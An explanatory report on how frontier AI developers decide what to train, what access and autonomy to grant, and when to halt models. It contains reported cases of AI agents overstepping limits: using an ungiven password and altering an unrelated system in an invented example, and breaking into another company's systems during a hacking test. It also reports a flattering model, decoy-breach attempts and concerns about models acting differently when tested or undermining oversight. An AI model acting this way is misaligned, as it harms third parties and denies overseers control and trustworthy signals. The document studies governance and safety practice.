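# How AI companies decide what to build, what data and autonomy to grant, and when to stop a system

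## The five decisions and the people who make them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Long before a model is released, people inside the company decide what to train, which colleagues may use the model and what it may access, and they keep making such decisions after release. Laws cover some of these decisions, and outside researchers test some models, but in late 2026 the companies still make most of the choices themselves. The stakes have risen because many models now work as agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent can act on its own mistake, without a person first having to follow its advice as with a chatbot.

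AI companies repeatedly make five decisions. They choose which systems to build or release. They choose what data and tools each system may reach, and engineers turn that choice into permissions, which are technical rights to read data, use a tool or change something. They set each system's autonomy, which is how much it may do before a person must approve, review or direct it. They choose how to detect failures. Finally, they decide who must intervene and when. Each of these choices creates decision points, which are moments when the company can allow, limit, delay or refuse something an AI system would do.

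Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish their internal rules at length. Other developers may work quite differently.

### Where the decisions fall in a model's life

In planning, a company decides what to train and how much computing power to use. It then trains the model. Internal deployment means using the model only inside the company, including for its own research, and external deployment means making it available to customers or the public. The company may later withdraw the model from some or all of its users, but this only works while the model stays on the company's own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone with a copy can keep running it.

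OpenAI's shorter list, in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, the measures that make harm less likely or less severe. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. During internal deployment, staff use the model outside that isolation, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. After external release, it also investigates what users have done.

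OpenAI's list omits planning and withdrawal, though the company has had to make both kinds of decision. In August 2026, after a security incident and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and scored error). It also paused such training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed its highest threshold for hacking ability. Its rules call for safeguards during the development of such a model, regardless of release plans. As for withdrawal, OpenAI once paused internal deployment of a new model after incidents in which steps that looked acceptable individually led to an outcome nobody would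 have approved.

The five decisions don't line up neatly with the five stages. Most come up early and then return.

| Decision | When it first comes up | When it comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems to build or release | Planning | Before staff get the model, and before customers do |
| What data and tools to grant | Training, once the model practises with tools | Whenever the company connects the model to something new |
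| How much autonomy to grant | Planning, in the choice of product | Internal deployment, then again for customers |
| How to detect failures | Training | At every later stage, with other failures to look for |
| When to intervene | Before training starts | After any serious alert or complaint, up to withdrawal |

Training used to have the fewest formal decision points of any stage, and OpenAI now wants to add more. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a specific activity is safe enough to go ahead, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now.

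A company can also prepare for withdrawal when it approves a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff who accept a model's remaining risk to write down why, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasoning.

### Why internal deployment matters

A frontier developer's best model is often one that customers can't buy yet. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) collected what little was public about this. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. The practice seems to have continued. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI staff probably had GPT-5.5 before the public did, and Anthropic staff probably had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 early.

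Companies use their own models internally partly to test them. OpenAI watches how a model behaves in its employees' real work and uses what it learns in deciding on release. The models are also useful. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Stix and colleagues expect the incentive to use models internally to grow. A company whose model can do the work of its scarce researchers may earn more by using the model than by selling it, and rivals can't learn from a model it doesn't release.

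The model also tends to have wider permissions inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, whereas an internal research system might read the company's code, write to parts of it, launch training runs and use other AI systems. They add that internal safeguards can be weaker because companies do research with "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request.

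In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their account of internal permissions hypothetical because nobody outside the companies had evidence either way. OpenAI has since supplied some. 日本時事新聞 reports that models in internal deployment there can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI describes the move to this stage as a big change in risk. So the worry about permissions was sound, at least for one company.

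The worry about weaker safeguards applies less to OpenAI. The company says that it applies the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff as to the public, and that it monitors all internal use of models with tools. It also generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to run an automatic reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to them. These are OpenAI's own claims, and it tightened its controls only after the July incident, but the claims are specific enough for someone with access to check.

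Stix and colleagues also argue that companies spend on the safety of public products partly to protect their reputations and to make something customers want, and that both motives weaken when only employees use the system. A developer still bears the full consequences when its agent wrecks its own code, if it notices the damage and has to repair it, but this is less true of harm to outsiders or of a subtle flaw that an internal model introduces into the training of its successor.

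Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper, like Stix and colleagues, treat a model as internally deployed only while nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, even one that customers can buy. These tasks include researching new models, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. If a company releases a model that has been writing its training code, the internal deployment ends on release day under the first definition, although the model can still reach everything inside the company that it could before. Charnock and colleagues' definition is better for tracking risk, but most writers use the first.

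### Who advises, who decides and who oversees

The main question about each body inside a company is whether it can only make recommendations or has stop authority, which is the power to halt training, deployment or a running system.

At OpenAI the advice comes from the Safety Advisory Group, a set of company leaders from different departments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, the group reads a model's test results, judges how much risk the safeguards leave, and recommends a course of action. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The group makes the final decision on smaller matters, including whether the framework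 covers a borderline model and whether to publish an incident when staff disagree.

Oversight belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the board as a whole. In September 2024, the journalist Jay Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee could itself delay launches over safety concerns, but OpenAI did not include that power in the framework it published seven months later. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

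Some of the authority to stop a system belongs to much more junior staff. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring has paged the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This means on-call staff can halt a training run, even though the far more senior Safety Advisory Group can't halt a product launch.

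Anthropic splits the work differently. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk, decides as well as advises. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The officer and the chief executive then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy. Requiring the officer's approval is useful only if the officer can withhold it without losing the job, and the policy's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for a disagreement between the two.

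Afterwards the officer and the chief executive send their decision, with the report and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the company's management. Usually the board and the Trust are only informed of the decision, but their explicit approval is required when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' systems pose anyway. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its consent to the choice of reviewers.

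The publication schedule weakens this oversight somewhat. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and a new release doesn't by itself require one. If the company concludes that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders can read why the company thought that was acceptable.

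### One coding agent, five decisions

Tarn Systems, an invented company, wants to sell a coding agent, and its managers are choosing between two designs. One suggests edits while a programmer watches. The other takes a bug report in the evening and returns a working fix in the morning. They choose the overnight agent because a rival already sells one. None of them thinks of this as a decision about autonomy, but it is one, because the agent has to work overnight without frequently stopping to ask the customer for permission.

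The decision about data and tools comes during training. An engineer wants the model to have live internet access so that it can fetch software packages as a real programmer would. The head of security refuses and supplies a frozen copy of the packages, which delays the work by three weeks. Refusing is easy because nobody depends on the agent yet. The team then notices that the agent does better when it can read old staff discussions about the code, so Tarn trains it with an archive of internal chat. From then on, the agent performs noticeably worse without chat, and every later argument about whether it should have access starts from that drop in performance.

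In March, Tarn gives the agent to 300 of its own engineers. The agent may read all of the company's code and chat, write to a separate copy of the code, and run tests. It may not access customer data, and a person must approve each change before it goes into the product. By May, the agent is proposing 900 changes a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 150 hours, the full-time work of about nineteen engineers. After ten weeks, Tarn drops the rule that a person must approve every change, rather than cap the agent's output or hire reviewers. A second model now approves the changes that look minor, about 70% of them, and people review the other 270.

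Somebody now has to notice when the second model gets it wrong. During training, Tarn had saved money on monitoring by recording only the commands the agent ran, not what it read. In June the log shows the agent opening a test database with a password nobody had given it. Presumably it found the password in the chat archive. Tarn can't tell what else the agent found there.

Release is due in September. Tarn's safety adviser recommends waiting until the logs are complete and requiring customers to approve every change to shared code. The chief executive, who has already signed contracts for overnight work, agrees to fix the logs but rejects the approval requirement. Each customer's agent starts with narrower permissions than Tarn's own, with access to only that customer's code and not to chat. But the agent was trained with access to chat, and customers complain about the quality of its work.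 Within a month, Tarn lets them connect their chat.

In November a customer reports that the agent has changed settings on a system unrelated to its task. The engineer on call has the authority to end that session and does so, but only the chief executive can withdraw the product. Tarn's own releases now depend on the agent, so shutting it off inside the company too would stop new releases for two weeks, and it would not undo the thousands of changes already in the code. The chief executive restricts the agent to working hours and requires a person to approve each change, which is roughly the product Tarn rejected in planning.

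Tarn could have reopened any of its earlier choices, though doing so became harder each month. Real companies do reopen such choices. When OpenAI rebuilt its research environments in the summer of 2026, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". An outsider would have had trouble seeing Tarn's drift at all. Charnock and colleagues want to close roughly this gap by having developers disclose how long internal models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and which uses the company forbids.

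### The range of control

Tarn's adviser could only advise, and the example leaves open who, if anyone, should have been able to overrule the chief executive. At one end of the possible answers lies unrestricted development, in which a company builds and releases what it likes under the same general law as any other business. At the other lies state control, in which a government decides what anyone may train or takes over the work itself. Stix and colleagues note in passing that frontier companies might one day merge with government projects. OpenAI and Anthropic currently operate somewhere between the two ends, and so do the four main views about who should control the decisions:

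- **Case-by-case judgement:** the company should weigh each model on its own evidence, because nobody can write good rules for systems that don't exist yet.
- **Advance commitments:** the company should publish promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met, for example if a model reaches a certain level of ability, so that commercial pressure can't settle the matter later.
- **Outside checks:** independent evaluators with real access should test what the company claims, because a company has obvious reasons to judge its own work kindly.
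- **Public authority:** governments should set limits and be able to order a stop, because the worst harms would fall on people who had no say.

People and companies often hold more than one of these positions. Anthropic calls its own policy voluntary, but also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. OpenAI leaves the final decision to its chief executive. It has also begun embedded assessments with four research organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In these reviews, independent evaluators work inside a company with access like that of its staff. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules.

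The views lead to different outcomes when people disagree about a particular model. Case-by-case judgement lets the executives decide, while advance commitments are supposed to hold them to their earlier promise unless they can rewrite it. An evaluator working inside Tarn might well have found the gap in the logs by June, and could have said so publicly. But without a legal power to order a delay, nobody outside the company could have kept the agent off the market in September.

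## The view that companies should bind themselves in advance

Tarn's chief executive had already signed contracts for overnight work when the safety adviser recommended waiting. Supporters of advance commitments would say that Tarn should have decided during planning, before it had an agent to sell, what would require a delay. For example, Tarn could have publicly promised that if the agent ever used a password nobody gave it, the company would not sell the agent until its logs recorded everything the agent read. The agent would have triggered the promise in June, and the chief executive would then have had to delay the release or break the promise in public.

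Frontier developers make if-then promises of this kind about much worse dangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### The case for promising early

The main argument is that a company's incentives change once it has trained a model. Before training, it doesn't know whether the model will be dangerous, so it can agree to a strict rule without giving up anything it already has. Afterward, it has spent the money, customers are waiting, and the people who judge the risk stand to gain by finding it acceptable. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about OpenAI's first policy, therefore praised making deployment and development depend on risk assessments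 "in a prespecified way".

A published promise also lets anyone compare a company's conduct with its own written rule. Without one, an outsider who dislikes a release can usually say only that they would have weighed the risks differently. Employees can make the comparison with better information. OpenAI lets its staff request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework.

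People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still make the same conditional promise. An executive who doubts that a model will ever help an amateur make a biological weapon gives up little by promising strong safeguards if one does. Anthropic (2026) writes in a history of its own policy that risk governance should be proportional and "exportable", so that other companies can adopt it. Such policies have spread fairly widely. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

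Engineers also know what to build when a company makes its promise early. OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the threshold that would require them, as it recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks AI abilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

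OpenAI starts with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as ability that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could open new ones. In biology, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can run the whole production process without a person.

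Staff then run automated tests on the model. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff test a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group weighs all the evidence together, so no score settles the matter automatically.

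If the model has reached High, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. Staff identify each plausible route to severe harm, choose safeguards to block it, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. They write this up in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, and the chief executive decides.

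A Critical finding calls for safeguards during development, well before release. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

### Anthropic's policies from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked in much the same way, pairing capability thresholds with standards of protection. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 standard, which required stricter security for the model's weights and stronger barriers to misuse.

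The first version, from September 2023, also committed Anthropic to testing every three months and to leaving a safety margin large enough that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and published the shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and Anthropic conceded that it couldn't predict such margins confidently with its methods.

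Anthropic concluded that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and in October 2024 it issued version 2.0, which extended the testing interval to six months. The missing margin was a more serious problem than the late test, which was easy to fix, because Anthropic had promised a measurement it did not know how to make. Outsiders learned of these problems because Anthropic disclosed them, so they can check a published promise only to the extent that the company also publishes what it did.

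Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, though a company's own staff often have the easiest access to a model's weights. In February 2026 it replaced the scheme with a policy that relies on regular risk reports.

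### How the companies' promises differ

That rewrite made Anthropic's entry in METR's comparison out of date, but the other entries are still useful. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight, though not always in the same companies' policies. The thresholds vary widely, even for a single danger such as hacking.

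| Developer | Hacking ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause extra expected harm "at severe scale" | Yes | Yes |
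| Meta | Can break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, among other scenarios | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Gives a low- to medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Yes | No |
| xAI | No set level; xAI relies on its models refusing to help | Yes | No |

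The same model could therefore trigger a halt at one company and only a review at another. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no hacking threshold either. It listed hacking as an ability that needed more investigation and left the safeguards for later.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the version METR compared, covers more kinds of danger than OpenAI's framework. One of its thresholds concerns models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind also outlines two levels for models that might undermine human control. At the first, a model reasons well enough about its situation, and acts stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out the danger without further safeguards. At the second, even monitoring the model's reasoning would not rule out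 that danger.

The companies also differ in who can set a promise aside. OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend, while at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, internal councils review and approve the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). These include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. Approval is a stronger power than advice, but its value depends on who sits on the councils and whether Google's executives can overrule them.

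### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. This was the first time OpenAI had to apply Critical, its highest threshold. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI announced the finding the next day and acted before it had proof. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI began setting up isolated test environments, tightening limits on network and tool access, and strengthening protection for the model's weights. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also had automatic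 monitors read Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

Because of these measures, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety research into the new environments first. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

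OpenAI paused some training that summer partly because agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into another company's systems in July. But it cited the threshold finding as its reason for extending monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and for applying its strictest security to work on the model. So the framework did change the company's behavior, even if it was not the only thing that slowed Astra down.

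During August, OpenAI looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical.

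In the same post, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities at first. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Supporters of advance commitments can take some encouragement from this. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to defeat "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerned browsers and one operating system. OpenAI could have used the word "many" as an excuse to argue that this definition had not been met. Instead, it restricted Astra while that was still in doubt and accepted delays to its own research.

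The halting rule fared worse. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't. The version in force in August described safeguards in detail only for High, so OpenAI worked out what Critical required when it already had Astra, and some smaller-scale work on the model continued under stricter controls. Advance commitments are supposed to prevent this. OpenAI also declared the threshold crossed and the safeguards sufficient on the same day, so Astra was never officially both Critical and under-protected. Any restraint OpenAI showed in August came before the strict form of the rule applied.

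### How firmly the promises bind

The policies leave important words undefined. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other defences behind those refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no figure for judging whether the defences together "sufficiently" minimise the risk. Well before Astra, Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) criticised the sections on safeguards for generally giving no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case supports this criticism more for the judgement of remaining risk than for the threshold itself.

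Exact numbers aren't obviously better, though. METR's comparison includes two of xAI's numerical conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. An outsider could check both, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass the second. Microsoft prefers thresholds in words because the science of measuring these risks is still at an early stage. OpenAI's combination of a fixed test score and a broader judgement seems more sensible than either, provided that the company publishes both so that readers can see when the two differ.

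A more basic weakness is that the tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it lists the possibility that models will behave differently under test as a subject for research. That possibility also affects tests of safeguards. After the July incident, OpenAI put models in a simulated version of the same situation, with decoy systems they could try to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the decoys would produce the same result.

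Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. It decided that the model could not, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it crossed that threshold. OpenAI similarly treated doubt as enough reason to restrict Astra.

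Putting the burden of proof on safety in this way is probably the best response to the weakness of the tests, but it has a drawback besides the added computing power and delay. If developers can no longer rule out dangerous abilities in any new model, every model will trigger the same safeguards, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. The decision to proceed will then depend almost entirely on judging how much risk remains, which is the least precise step in the procedure.

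Companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI's leaders approve changes to the framework through the same process they use for releases, and by 19 August they were preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after missing a deadline and narrowed a security standard, but it also added a threshold.

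Defenders reply that a company must be able to correct a rule that proves unworkable, such as Anthropic's sixfold margin, and that it suffers consequences when it weakens a public rule. Anthropic marks the changes in most new versions, so critics can find them. Even disappointed supporters tend to want the policies kept. The supporter whose forum post praised rules set in advance later withdrew most of the praise for OpenAI's first framework and called for lower thresholds, but still preferred the framework to having none.

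Making a rule public makes weakening it more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. California's law also requires developers to follow the framework they publish, but lets them choose its thresholds. A company could go further by promising not to loosen the rules for any model it has already trained. Tarn could then have written a weaker promise for its next agent, but between June and September it could not have dropped the one about passwords.

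## The view that companies should judge each case

A promise about passwords would have restrained Tarn's agent in June, but it would not have covered the failure in November, when the agent changed settings on a system unrelated to its task. Nobody at Tarn had foreseen that. Supporters of case-by-case judgement think such unforeseen failures are normal with AI. A company that fixes its rules early guards against the dangers it can already imagine, and may keep spending effort on them after worse ones appear.

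### Why judgement might beat rules

A developer knows more about its own models than anyone else. It has the training records, logs and unpublished test results, and its staff can often run another experiment the same day. Outsiders depend on the company for much of this information. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had to share a private version of its report and extensive other unpublished data. However, the company that knows the most about a danger isn't necessarily the most willing to act on it.

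Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives several examples from the company's first policy. In 2023, Anthropic made a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, it decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't require them. It also dropped a rule that set aside a fixed 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities in tests, because new research can make a specific method obsolete. And it stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

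The third argument is that limited use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so a developer should release models gradually and learn from what happens. Formal studies can also be too slow. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Internal use can also reveal failures. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model after acceptable-looking steps added up to an unacceptable outcome, which a test of single steps would probably have missed.

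Learning this way works only if the first failures are small and the company can withdraw the model. It suits a chatbot that gives poor advice much better than a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because even one user who succeeded could cause too much harm.

The company also has to check for the right problems. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, discovered that the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts, and began withdrawing it three days later. It later called the launch the wrong decision. The small trial didn't reveal the problem because people tend to enjoy flattery. OpenAI found it soon after the full release, but would also have found it by listening to the testers.

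### Few limits beyond ordinary law

Some people would leave development almost entirely to companies and existing law. The investor Marc Andreessen, probably the best known of them, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI companies, large and small, "should be allowed to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can". He argued that hacking, theft and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so the authorities can already prevent or prosecute them. He thinks special rules for AI would protect big companies from competitors, and that letting China take the lead would be dangerous.

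This position is strongest where a person does the harm and a court can remedy it afterwards. When an agent causes harm that nobody intended, there may be no criminal to prosecute. The victims could still sue the developer for negligence, but no payment would make up for a pandemic.

The AI safety researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also argues for speed, but accepts that the danger is serious. He thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. He no longer finds such an agreement plausible and concludes that "racing is the right move", both for profit and for most people now alive. His conclusion depends heavily on the claim that countries can't cooperate.

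US federal policy leaned strongly towards few limits on AI in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. The White House's July AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

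By autumn 2026 the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence also advocated steps similar to embedded assessments across the industry. But Amodei was still asking for legislation at the end of November, so federal policy largely leaves companies to decide whether to launch.

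### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic moved a long way towards case-by-case judgement on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a public commitment from the earlier version. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't build those measures in time.

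Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises only the first. In the current version, the two lists differ most for the most capable models.

| Ability of the model | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ASL-3 standard | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
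| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make an argument that holds even for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| Could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successor | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on monitoring | Make a strong argument that the model won't make a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely |
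| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, the models themselves, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that reaches the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make the argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Both conditions are hard to meet, because a company rarely knows what its rivals have in training, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make the argument.

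The other two new elements are documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company grades itself against them. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it fell short. In Risk Reports, the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify going ahead. If it thinks the risk is high, it must say so even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rests its case about misaligned models on eight claims, lists ways the case could be wrong, and includes a review of the assessment written by the company's own model, Claude.

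### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, nearly all of which he supports. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the old policy worked when it set a goal that staff could reach with effort. His main example is Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Making the filters work required cooperation from people in many departments, who had other priorities and different opinions about the danger. They cooperated because the company had a public goal that its leaders backed.

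Security went less well. Staff concentrated on a handful of measures for protecting model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop skilled employees from stealing weights they were authorised to use, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available.

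Karnofsky thought the next standards were worse. People generally understood them to require protection against states, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so much that the effect would be the same. Everyone involved in assessing a model therefore knew that a positive finding would lead to a pause or equally severe restrictions. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

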